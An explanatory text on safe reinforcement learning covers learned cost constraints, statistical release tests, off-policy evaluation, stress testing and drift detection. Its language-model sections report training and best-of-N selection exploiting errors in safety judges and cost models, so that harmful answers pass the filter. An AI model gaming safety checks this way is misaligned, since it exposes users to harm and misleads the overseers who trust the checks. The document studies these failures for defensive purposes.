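With the standard model, the learned cost on Button was $-0.5$, just inside its limit of zero, while the true cost exceeded its limit by almost 11. That model also labelled slightly more Button episodes correctly than PbCRL did (82% against 80%), so label accuracy is a poor guide to whether the average cost is right. RLSF instead overestimated cost, and its policy earned a return of 5.8 on Goal, where the others earned more than 23. On three running and walking tasks, the standard model exceeded the limit of 5 by less than 1 or not at all.

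PbCRL's results depend on $\delta$. On Goal, the true cost was 27.5 with $\delta=0.1$, 18.5 with $\delta=1$ and 16.5 with $\delta=2$. The researchers could tell which value worked because they knew the true cost, but a team with an unknown constraint can't. Wrong preference labels also make the learned cost distribution less accurate. With clean labels on Goal, its distance from the true distribution was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the standard model. With 30% of the labels wrong, the distances rose to 82.8 and 79.6. On a driving task with a blocked road, the two distances were almost equal even with clean labels (5.9 and 6.0), yet only PbCRL kept within the limit. Its advantage may therefore come partly from something other than the overall shape of the distribution.

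Engineers also have to check a learned limit together with the cost. Low and Kumar note that adding the same constant to the limit and to an episode's total cost leaves the predicted label unchanged. For example, a total of 3 against a limit of 2 fits the labels as well as a total of 13 against a limit of 12.

### Safety signals that miss some harm

The signal behind a constraint, whether written or learned, can have false negatives, which are harmful events recorded as safe. Suppose the delivery robot's sensor misses 30% of too-near steps at random. A recorded average of 2 then means a true average of about 2.9, and engineers can compensate by lowering the recorded limit to 1.4. If the sensor instead misses every wheelchair user, lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem, because the policy can learn to save time by squeezing past wheelchair users, and the sensor won't record any of those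 steps as too near.

Most tests of noisy labels cover the easier kinds of error. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) flipped randomly chosen safety labels, and performance declined gradually as more labels were flipped. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) added false warnings but no missed dangers.

In *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) trained a "safety estimator" alongside the controller of a simulated pendulum to find unsafe states that the safety monitor classified as safe. Violations fell by 37%. The team left open how to ensure that the estimator covers every unsafe state.

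Missed dangers can also contaminate later training. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes data in which the only safety label records whether a monitor stopped the episode. If the monitor missed a violation, the episode is labeled safe.

### Language models trained against a learned cost

Engineers who train language models often have to learn the cost function, because nobody can write a formula for harmful text. Safe RLHF learns separate models of helpfulness and harm from people's comparisons. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping the expected learned cost under a limit, as described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

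The learned cost can be too high. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives two examples of harmless answers that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe (0.80 and 0.70), apparently because they contained sensitive words, though two examples don't show how common the error is. Part of the cause is that comparisons outnumber safe-or-unsafe labels. Ten answers to the same question give 45 pairs but only ten labels, and each comparison of two harmless answers makes one of them look more harmful.

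A learned cost that is too low for some harmful answers is more dangerous, because training can steer the model towards them. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. They used its verdicts as a reward, not as a constraint, but training can exploit errors in a cost model in the same way. They trained two small language models and used other judges, which had no influence on training, to count harmful answers that Jev confidently passed.

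When the reward was based on Jev's probability, these answers became rarer in all 11 runs, significantly so in seven, according to the main reference judge. In the main run on Llama, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. The researchers then rounded Jev's output to "safe" or "unsafe", so that an answer with a 49% probability of harm earned the same reward as one with 1%. With this reward, the rate of these answers rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. A team that relied only on a standard test of harmful behaviour would still have accepted both models, because the success rate of attacks fell from 29% to about 16%.

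The absolute rates are uncertain. Two people reviewed 200 answers from late in training and judged only 13.3% of the suspected misses in that sample to be harmful. They also agreed poorly with each other. The review didn't cover early training, so it can't show whether the true rate rose or fell.

Selecting among answers can exploit errors even without further training. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems that generate $N$ answers, discard those that a safety filter rejects and return the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose a share $p$ of generated answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The probability of returning an unsafe answer is then at least

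$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p=1\%$, that is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. The effect was smaller in the language-model experiment, where the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one answer to 13.4% with 256. With the same answers and filter but a different reward model, it fell to 6.8%. The harm therefore depends on how many mistakes the filter makes and whether the reward favours them.

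### How to check a constraint

A team can start by testing the constraint on episodes that people have labelled safe or unsafe and that were not used in training. It should count unsafe episodes passed and safe episodes blocked separately. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test episodes are unsafe, and the constraint passes 20 of them and blocks 10 of the 950 safe ones. It is 97% accurate but misses 40% of the unsafe episodes. A constraint that passed everything would still be 95% accurate. In Lee and colleagues' offline test, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and confidently blocked no harmless ones.

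Keeping the test labels separate protects the check from errors in the training labels. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses held-out safety labels to decide whether to certify a policy. Flipping the preference labels used in training lowered its policies' scores but never invalidated the certificate. Labels aren't enough to check a constraint on the average, as the Button result shows. People also need to measure how bad some of the unsafe episodes were, for instance by watching video and counting the steps in which the agent was too close.

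Disagreement among plausible constraints shows where more information is needed. On the grid, all eight candidates forbid x, but only four forbid e, so someone should inspect e before the robot goes there. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Bayesian methods that assign probabilities to candidate constraints. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works with all the cost functions that explain the expert's behavior.

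Agreement between constraints is weaker evidence, as it was for the cost critics, because they can share the same errors. Llama-Guard-3, another safety classifier, also missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev missed. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only about three misses. Similarly, if every candidate constraint for the delivery robot uses only distance to people, they will all ignore the blocked fire exit.

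Engineers can look for harms the constraint doesn't cover by reviewing episodes with high reward and zero cost. If a delivery robot can save time by breaking an unwritten rule, the violations will tend to be among its fastest deliveries. Someone who knows the building should watch the top 20 or so, paying particular attention to any that beat experienced staff travelling between the same two points. The robot may have found a better route, or it may be breaking a rule that the staff follow. The reviewer should also watch a random sample of the other zero-cost episodes, since some harms don't increase reward.

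Incident records that don't depend on the cost signal can also help show what it misses. Suppose staff report 40 incidents in a month, and the robot's log records a cost for 28 of them. If nine of the other 12 involve blocked doors, the cost function needs a new term. If those nine are close passes, the distance sensor is a likelier cause. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of incidents. If the log contains 140 genuine incidents, and the two sources catch incidents independently, the estimate is $140\times 40/28=200$. If both sources tend to miss the same incidents because they are hard to notice, the true total is higher.

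### Harm that nobody measures

A check that uses only the system's own records can't detect a harm that those records don't capture. Suppose a hospital robot's motor keeps patients awake at night, but the robot has no microphone, the reviewers watch silent video, and nobody asks the patients how they slept. The logs, labels and incident reports would be the same if the motor were silent, so any check based only on them would give the same result in both cases.

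Demonstrations could contain evidence of the harm if experienced staff avoid the ward at night, but an algorithm might infer a different reason for their detour. Finding the harm reliably requires a new source of information, such as interviews with patients or a sound meter on the ward.

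## Testing a trained policy before release

After training, engineers can freeze the policy and run it on fresh episodes. Those episodes had no influence on the policy, so engineers can use ordinary statistics on them to bound how often, or how badly, it breaks its constraint.

### Bounding the violation rate

Suppose the delivery robot has a per-episode limit, and a team wants evidence that fewer than 1% of episodes exceed it. If the true violation rate is $p$ and episodes are independent, the probability of $n$ episodes without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The team needs enough episodes that a policy with a rate of 1% or more would have a clean record at most 5% of the time:

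$$(1-0.01)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}=298.1$$

At 95% confidence, 299 clean episodes support "under 1%". Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 gives 2,994.2, so "under 0.1%" takes 2,995 clean episodes. The number needed to support "under $p$" is about $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

The 95% describes the test, not the chance that a policy that passes is safe. Suppose a team tests 1,000 policies, of which 990 have a violation rate of 1% and ten have a rate of 0.1%. About 49 of the bad policies and seven of the good ones will pass, so about 87% of the policies that pass are bad.

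The test also rejects many acceptable policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A team can allow for some bad luck by running a longer test, since 473 episodes with at most one violation, or 628 with at most two, also support the claim that the rate is under 1%. But it has to choose the length in advance. If it plans to stop at 299 episodes after no violations and continue to 473 after one, a policy with a rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

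These figures assume that the episodes are independent. If the 299 episodes come from ten simulated days, and a day that starts crowded stays crowded, the team may have closer to ten independent observations than 299.

An overall rate can also hide a fault that affects few people. In the earlier example, the robot meets a wheelchair user in one of every 400 episodes. If it crowded every wheelchair user it met, and nobody else, its violation rate would be 0.25%, still "under 1%". To support the same claim about wheelchair users, the team needs 299 episodes with a wheelchair user and no violations. Collecting these from random deliveries would take about 120,000 episodes, but a simulator can put a wheelchair user in every episode.

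### Bounding the mean cost

Testing a policy against a limit on average cost requires an upper bound on its true mean cost. The best-known such bound is Hoeffding's inequality. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) states it for $n$ independent values between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by no more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For costs between 0 and $b$, this margin is multiplied by $b$.

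The delivery robot's episodes last 200 steps, so its cost can be anything from 0 to 200. Its true mean is 1.5 and its limit is 2, which leaves room for a margin $m$ of 0.5. At 95% confidence that takes

$$n=\frac{b^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2m^2}=\frac{200^2\times 2.996}{2\times 0.5^2}\approx 240{,}000$$

episodes. At 50 deliveries a day, a single real robot would need 13 years. (Even then it would fail about half the time, whenever its sample mean came out slightly above 1.5, so the team would want a few more episodes.)

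The number is so large because Hoeffding's inequality uses nothing about the costs except their range. It has to hold even for a robot whose cost is 0 in half its episodes and 200 in the other half, with a standard deviation of 100. The delivery robot's is 6.5. The bound that Maurer and Pontil prove, the empirical Bernstein bound, takes advantage of this by using the sample variance $V_n$. For values between 0 and 1, the margin is

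$$\sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The first term shrinks as the variance falls, and the second allows for a sample whose variance is lower than the true variance. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the 2 in $\ln(2/\delta)$ comes from splitting the permitted error between the estimates of the variance and the mean.

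For the delivery robot, this bound reaches a margin of 0.5 after about 6,250 episodes, if the sample variance is close to the true one. The table compares it with two other methods, both of which also require independent episodes:

| Method | What it assumes about the costs | Episodes for a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | They lie between 0 and 200 | 240,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | They lie between 0 and 200 | 6,250 |
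| Bennett | They lie between 0 and 200, and the team knows the true variance | 1,730 |
| Student's t | The sample mean is close to normally distributed | 460 |

The gap between the second and third rows can shrink, even though nobody knows the true variance of a new policy. According to *Empirical Bernstein in smooth Banach spaces* (2024), a later bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas is as narrow as one that uses the true variance when samples are large.

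The t-test is usually fine when costs are moderate, but it is risky when disasters are rare. For example, a policy with a cost of 200 in 1.1% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean cost of 2.2. This is over the limit, so a 95% test should pass the policy at most 5% of the time. With 463 episodes, the t-test passes it whenever the sample contains two disasters or fewer, which happens 12% of the time.

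Engineers can also reduce the range. If the robot shuts down after 30 too-near steps, both in the test and after release, no episode can have more than 30, and even Hoeffding's inequality needs only about 5,400 episodes.

### The Seldonian safety test

A bound is valid for a policy that the team chose before looking at the test episodes. If the team used the same episodes to choose the policy, the measured cost is too low, for much the same reason that a cost critic underestimates the cost of actions chosen for their low estimated cost. Suppose a team has 20 policies, and each has a cost of 30 in one episode out of twelve and zero in the rest, for a true mean of 2.5. After 100 episodes each, the lowest of the 20 measured means will be about 1.1 on average, well below the limit of 2.

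Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built a framework around keeping the two jobs apart. They call it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour $g$, which should be at or below zero, and a tolerated error probability $\delta$. For the delivery robot, $g$ would be the mean cost minus 2. The designer then has to build an algorithm $a$ that, given random data $D$, satisfies

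$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The usual method is to split the data at the start. The algorithm uses one part to train and choose a single candidate policy. It uses the other part once, to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's $g$. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the team keeps its existing policy.

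A safe candidate can still get the result "No Solution Found". With 1,000 test episodes and a t-test, the delivery robot, whose true mean is 1.5, passes only about 75% of the time. When it fails, the sensible response is to collect more evidence or train a safer candidate. Relaxing $\delta$ after seeing the result would be a mistake.

Thomas and colleagues tested the framework in a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, where they defined undesirable behaviour as an increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the patient's existing treatment. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed treatments that caused such an increase, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it needed three to six months of data to find an improvement. By the calculation given earlier, zero failures in 200 trials supports a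 failure rate under about 1.5%. Because the comparison was with the existing treatment, a patient whose treatment was already poor would have no assurance of reaching an acceptable level of safety.

An unsafe policy can be restricted instead of rejected. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method that rejects enough of an unsafe model's outputs to bring the expected risk down to the target. A Seldonian algorithm can't do this for a model that someone else trained. However, the method's guarantee is weaker, because it limits risk on average, whereas the Seldonian bound limits the chance of releasing a policy that breaks its constraint.

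### Testing many candidates

Few teams stop after one failed test. They retrain, test again, and release the first policy that passes. If 20 unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%$$

The standard correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates each tested at 0.25%, the chance that any unsafe one passes is at most $20\times 0.25\%=5\%$, whether or not their results are independent. The required number of episodes grows slowly with the number of candidates because the bounds depend on the logarithm of $\delta$. Hoeffding's margin for a set of candidates $\mathcal F$ contains $\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$, and $\ln(20/0.05)$ is exactly twice $\ln(1/0.05)$. Testing 20 candidates therefore takes twice as many episodes per candidate as testing one,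 for the same margin. For the clean-record test at 1%, the requirement rises from 299 episodes to 597.

That correction works for a list of candidates that the team fixes in advance. If engineers study the failures in the test episodes and retrain to remove them, the next candidate depends on the test data, so the team needs new episodes for every round. It must also limit the total chance of error over any number of rounds. It can allow 2.5% for the first round, 1.25% for the second and so on, halving each time, which keeps the total below 5%. The first clean-record test would then need 368 episodes and the second 437.

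The correction also requires an honest count. A candidate that an engineer tested informally and discarded still used up part of the budget.

### High-confidence safety for language models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the Seldonian test to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF. The threshold $\tau$ for the expected learned cost is normally zero.

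During training, HC-RLHF uses a stricter version of the constraint:

$$\text{mean cost}+K\times\text{standard deviation of cost}\le\tau$$

The factor $K$ is a deliberately inflated version of the final test's margin. Without it, training would push the mean cost up to the threshold, and a model at the threshold nearly always fails. The final test is a t-test with $\delta=0.1$ on 4,000 prompts not used in training, which is enough prompts to make its margin only 0.02 standard deviations.

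The researchers first repeated the whole procedure 30 times on a small model, resampling 1,000 training prompts each time, and checked every result on a large separate set. None of the 30 models was unsafe. If the trials were independent, that would support a failure rate under 9.5%, just below the promised limit of 10%. But all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. The cautious training alone may have made the models safe.

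In a second experiment they tightened the threshold, training one model with each method at each setting:

| Threshold $\tau$ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

That result is suggestive, but Chittepu and colleagues caution that a single trial can't establish a failure rate. They also used the language model GPT-4o mini to compare how two versions of a Llama model, one trained with HC-RLHF and the other with Safe RLHF, answered 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties.

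A bigger difficulty is that "safe" here means a low average score from the learned cost model. The cost model is open to all the errors of learned constraints, and one is worse than usual because Chittepu and colleagues trained it only on comparisons, without the additional terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, so a mean cost below zero does not correspond to any fixed level of actual harm, however tight the confidence bound. A team would have to check the zero point against answers that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test.

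### Testing a policy on another policy's records

Fresh episodes are sometimes too dangerous to collect. A hospital, for example, can't give patients insulin doses from an untested policy to see whether it is safe. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the new policy's cost from episodes that an older policy produced. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to run the Seldonian test on recorded data.

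The basic method, importance sampling, multiplies each recorded episode's cost $C$ by a weight:

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its start state, its actions and its transitions. The start state and the transitions don't depend on the policy, so they cancel in the ratio, and $w$ equals $P_{\text{new}}(\tau)/P_{\text{old}}(\tau)$. Averaging $wC$ over old episodes therefore gives

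$$\sum_\tau P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\,C(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_{\text{new}}(\tau)\,C(\tau)$$

which is the new policy's expected cost. The old policy must have had some chance of doing everything that the new one does. If it never squeezed past wheelchair users, no weighting can recover what happens when the new policy tries.

Suppose the delivery robot meets one person per episode. Squeezing past has a cost of 10 and waiting has a cost of 0. The old policy waited half the time, and the new one waits 80% of the time. Each record of squeezing past has a weight of $0.2/0.5=0.4$, so it contributes 4. The other half of the records, where the robot waited, contribute 0. The average is 2, which matches the new policy's true cost of $0.2\times 10$.

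The weights can grow very large over long episodes. A ratio of only 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of $1.1^{50}\approx 117$. If the other 99 episodes in a set of 100 have weights near 1, that one episode would count for more than all of them combined.

The method fails when the policies differ more. If the robot in the example meets 50 people per episode, a typical record contains 25 waits and 25 squeezes and has a weight of 0.000014. The average weight is still 1 in theory, but only because a few very rare records have weights of up to 16 billion. The standard deviation is about 2,200, so even with 10,000 records the standard error of the average weight would be 22. A sample will almost certainly contain none of the huge weights, and the estimated cost will be far too low. The sample variance will also be small, so it won't reveal the error.

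Zorzi and colleagues keep the error on the safe side by measuring desirable behaviour instead of cost, looking for a lower bound, and capping very large values. Capping a measure of good behaviour can only make the policy look worse, whereas capping a weighted cost would hide harm. A team whose episode costs range from 0 to 200 could do the same by scoring each episode as 200 minus its cost.

They also compare two refinements of the estimate. Per-decision importance sampling weights each step's cost only by the ratios up to that step. The doubly robust estimator adds a model's predictions, so that the weights apply only to the model's mistakes:

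$$\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(w_{\le t}\big(c_t-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)+w_{\le t-1}\hat V(s_t)\Big)$$

Here $w_{\le t}$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$, $\hat Q$ is the predicted cost of an action under the new policy, and $\hat V$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over that policy's actions. In the one-person example, suppose the model predicts a cost of 9 for squeezing. Then $\hat V=0.2\times 9=1.8$. A record of squeezing gives $0.4\times(10-9)+1.8=2.2$, and a record of waiting gives 1.8. The average is again 2, but the two values are 0.4 apart instead of 4. The estimate stays correct on average even if the model is poor, as long as the team knows the old policy's probabilities and trains the model on separate data.

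In experiments on a two-player version of blackjack lasting at most ten turns, the test had to find a policy that agreed with its teammate often enough. With per-decision importance sampling it never returned a policy, even with 10,000 recorded episodes, but with the doubly robust estimator it began to return policies at about 5,000. With very little data, it sometimes chose a bad policy when it used the t-test, but not when it used an extended version of the empirical Bernstein bound. These episodes were short, and a robot that makes 200 decisions per episode would usually need either far more data or a new policy very close to the old one.

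Some methods deliberately take the second route. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) lets the new policy depart from the old one mainly where the records contain plenty of data, and requires it to do at least as well on every objective. The guarantee allows for some error, and the size of that allowance depends heavily on the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, permitting a deviation of just 0.01 in the paper's measure allows a loss equal to the largest possible total reward, so the guarantee is meaningful only when the changes are very small.

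### Searching for rare violations

Random testing finds rare faults slowly. If a violation happens once in 100,000 episodes, 2,995 random episodes have a 97% chance of missing it. Falsification searches for violations by choosing test conditions to make the policy fail. In a simulator, the search can control when pedestrians stop, which way they turn and how much noise the sensors produce.

A search with complete freedom will find silly failures. Another car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. Their method looks for the most likely path to failure instead. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

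$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t}\;P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\in E$$

where $E$ is the set of failure states and the actions $a$ belong to the tester. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the tester can use reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step for choosing likely disturbances and a penalty for ending without a failure.

Suppose the search finds two ways to make the delivery robot crowd someone. In the first, a person stops suddenly (1 in 100) just as the distance sensor drops a reading (1 in 50). In the second, three people step into the robot's path one after another (1 in 100 each). If the events are independent, the first has a probability of 1 in 5,000 and the second 1 in a million. The method ranks the first higher because it is more likely, and engineers should prioritize fixing it for the same reason.

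Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers. They also built a version that runs an old and a new system side by side and searches for cases where only the new one fails. A team that has retrained a policy can use this version to look for failures that retraining introduced.

Because the search is rewarded for likely events, it may learn to produce only those and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. A common fix is to add a hint, such as a reward for bringing the car and the pedestrian closer together. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores promising states and returns to them, and found failures without such hints where other methods found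 none. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than a tree search did, with less computation.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original adaptive stress testing method tends to find accidents that no driver could have avoided, and to repeatedly find the same kind. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider variety of failures.

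### Model checking a simplified policy

Model checking can prove that a model contains no path to failure with more than a given probability, which a search can't do. It examines every state and transition, so the model must be small enough for this to be feasible. For a learned policy, engineers usually have to build such a model by grouping similar states into a graph and estimating the probability of each transition from recorded episodes.

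The proof applies only to the graph built from the records. Suppose the robot enters a crowded corridor in 10% of episodes and crowds someone in 5% of those, so the true probability of a violation is 0.5% per episode. If the records contain 20 visits to the corridor, there is a 36% chance that none of them includes a violation. In that case, the graph would have no transition from the corridor to a violation, and the checker would correctly compute a violation probability of zero for the graph, but that figure would be wrong for the robot.

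Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*. They summarised each policy as a graph, checked it with a program called Storm, and then searched for violations from the states that looked riskiest. When the search reached a state that resembled the recorded data, it altered the state to make it less familiar. It counted a violation whenever the prediction of a cost critic (which they call a risk critic) exceeded a threshold.

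They tested policies for two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and for simulated insulin dosing. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found many more on the navigation tasks, and it went on finding them after the researchers added a shield that switches to a safer policy when predicted risk is high:

| Task | Search, no shield | Storm, with shield | Search, with shield |
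|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94 | 0 | 63 |
| Navigation2 | 86 | 0 | 57 |

A team that relied on Storm alone would have concluded that the shield had solved the problem, partly because the graphs were only rough copies of the policies. The graph's action matched the policy's in 83% of the grouped states on Navigation2, 51% on Maze and 37% on insulin dosing. When Le and colleagues grouped the states with a simpler method, the match was worse, and Storm found two violations on Navigation2 and none on the other tasks.

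This study counts a violation whenever the risk critic predicts high risk, even if no collision occurs. The search also altered states directly, so it may have put the robot in situations that it could never reach by itself. Engineers should therefore treat each finding as unconfirmed until they have replayed it from an ordinary start state and measured the true cost. Storm's findings need the same check, because the graph and the policy often disagreed.

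The paper guarantees that the combined method will detect any violation with high probability. This guarantee assumes that every unsafe path either appears in the graph or starts in a state already flagged as risky, and that the risk critic is accurate everywhere. If a team could confirm both assumptions, the search would be largely unnecessary.

On insulin dosing, another search method, DRLFuzz, found the most violations (100), but they were much closer to the recorded data than those Le and colleagues' search found. Which result is more useful depends on the purpose of the test, because failures near the data are probably more common in use, while those farther from it are more likely to surprise the team.

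### What a search result is worth

A single failure that recurs on replay proves that the policy can break its constraint. It proves a fault in the policy only if a better policy could have avoided the failure. If a car hit a pedestrian, engineers can check this by replaying the same disturbances with a controller that brakes as early as it can. If that controller also hits the pedestrian, the collision was unavoidable, as when a child runs out from behind a door, and retraining won't help.

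The number of failures found in a search does not measure how often the policy fails in normal use, because the search deliberately seeks out failures. Finding 94 violations in 100 search episodes is compatible with a rate of one in a million in normal use. Engineers can estimate the normal rate by using importance weights again, this time on the disturbances. Suppose an accident that normally happens in one episode in 100,000 happens in a tenth of the search episodes, and each accident has a weight of 1/10,000. Then 1,000 episodes with 100 accidents give an estimate of $100/(1{,}000\times 10{,}000)$, or one in 100,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies the empirical Bernstein bound to this kind of problem. Over long episodes the weights become as unmanageable as they are for recorded data, and the estimate leaves out any type of accident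 that the search never produces.

It makes sense to search before running the random test, since every repair changes the policy and invalidates the episodes collected so far.

A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. The policy may be safe, or the search may have got stuck, lacked control over the disturbance that matters, or run out of time. Random episodes without a failure, by contrast, support an upper bound on the failure rate, such as "under 1%". Engineers can check how much to trust a search by planting faults. For example, they can make ten copies of the policy, break each in a different way (one ignores wheelchairs, another brakes half a second late), and run the same search on all ten. If it misses three of them, it could easily have missed a real fault too.

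## Detecting that the environment has changed

Test results from before release apply to the conditions in which engineers ran the tests. Once the delivery robot is at work, its brakes wear, or someone bumps a sensor or lays a smoother floor, and the old results may no longer hold. Out-of-distribution detection looks for signs that a running system is operating outside its training conditions. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that in reinforcement learning this concerns the system's interaction with its environment as well as its data. The robot's actions affect what it observes next, so worn brakes can lead it into situations it never met in training.

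A detector scores how unusual each step is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually fit it to runs without faults, so they don't need examples of faults.

### What a detector can measure

The simplest detectors score single observations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation lies from the average of the clean observations, allowing for the spread of each reading and the correlations between them. A kernel density estimate gives a high score where few clean observations lie nearby. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation and reconstructs it, and its score is the reconstruction error. Any of these should detect a distance reading of 40 metres in a 3-metre corridor. They can't detect a fault that leaves every observation plausible, such as a half-second delay in the robot's camera images, because each image still shows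 an ordinary corridor.

Other detectors compute statistics over a window of recent observations, such as the average, the spread and the change from step to step. A distance reading that jumps between 1 and 3 metres is plausible at each step but not as a sequence. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an episode's mean and its similarity to a summary of the training data. It reports accuracy about 5 percentage points above strong alternatives, with about a six-hundredth of the computation. But a window of observations doesn't include the robot's commands, so a robot with worn brakes can look like a healthy one that is braking gently.

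To tell those two apart, a detector needs a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) trains $M$ neural networks on clean runs. Each network draws $K$ possible next states, and the score is the squared error of the closest one:

$$z_t=\min_{m\le M,\;k\le K}\big\|s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

Suppose the robot receives a command to brake, and three sampled predictions of its next speed are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 metres per second. The score is the squared difference between the actual speed and the closest prediction. If the actual speed is 0.55, the score is 0.0025. If the brakes are worn and the speed is 0.90, the score is 0.09. Using the closest sample keeps the score low when several outcomes are normal, for example when a pedestrian may step left or right.

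A slow fault may barely affect the next step. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, therefore also predicted 10 and 20 steps ahead, and the longer predictions helped detect slow sensor drift. The drawback is delay, since a prediction 20 steps ahead can't be checked until 20 steps have passed.

Disagreement among the models is a different measure, though it can use the same networks:

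$$z_t=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\big\|\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

Here $\bar s_{t+1}$ is the average prediction. The formula doesn't include the actual next state, so if three networks predict speeds of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, the score is 0.00007 whether the robot slows down or not. Disagreement can reveal that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, but not that a familiar situation now has a different outcome.

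In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a simulated car's model on 1,500 runs, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, but the disagreement score stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

### Adding up small errors with CUSUM

One large prediction error may be bad luck, while a long run of slightly raised errors probably isn't. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from 1954 that adds up the excess:

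$$g_t=\max\big(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k\big)$$

Here $e_t$ is the error at step $t$, $\nu$ is the average error in clean runs, and the slack $k$ is the excess that engineers are willing to ignore. The detector raises an alarm when $g_t$ reaches a chosen level.

With a reference error of 0.10, a slack of 0.05 and an alarm level of 1, a steady error of 0.25 adds $0.25-0.10-0.05=0.10$ to the sum per step, so the alarm comes after about 10 steps. A steady error of 0.12 would change the sum by $-0.03$ per step, so the sum stays at zero and the alarm never comes, although the error is 20% above normal. A single error of 0.90 raises the sum from zero to 0.75, and 15 steps at the normal error bring it back to zero.

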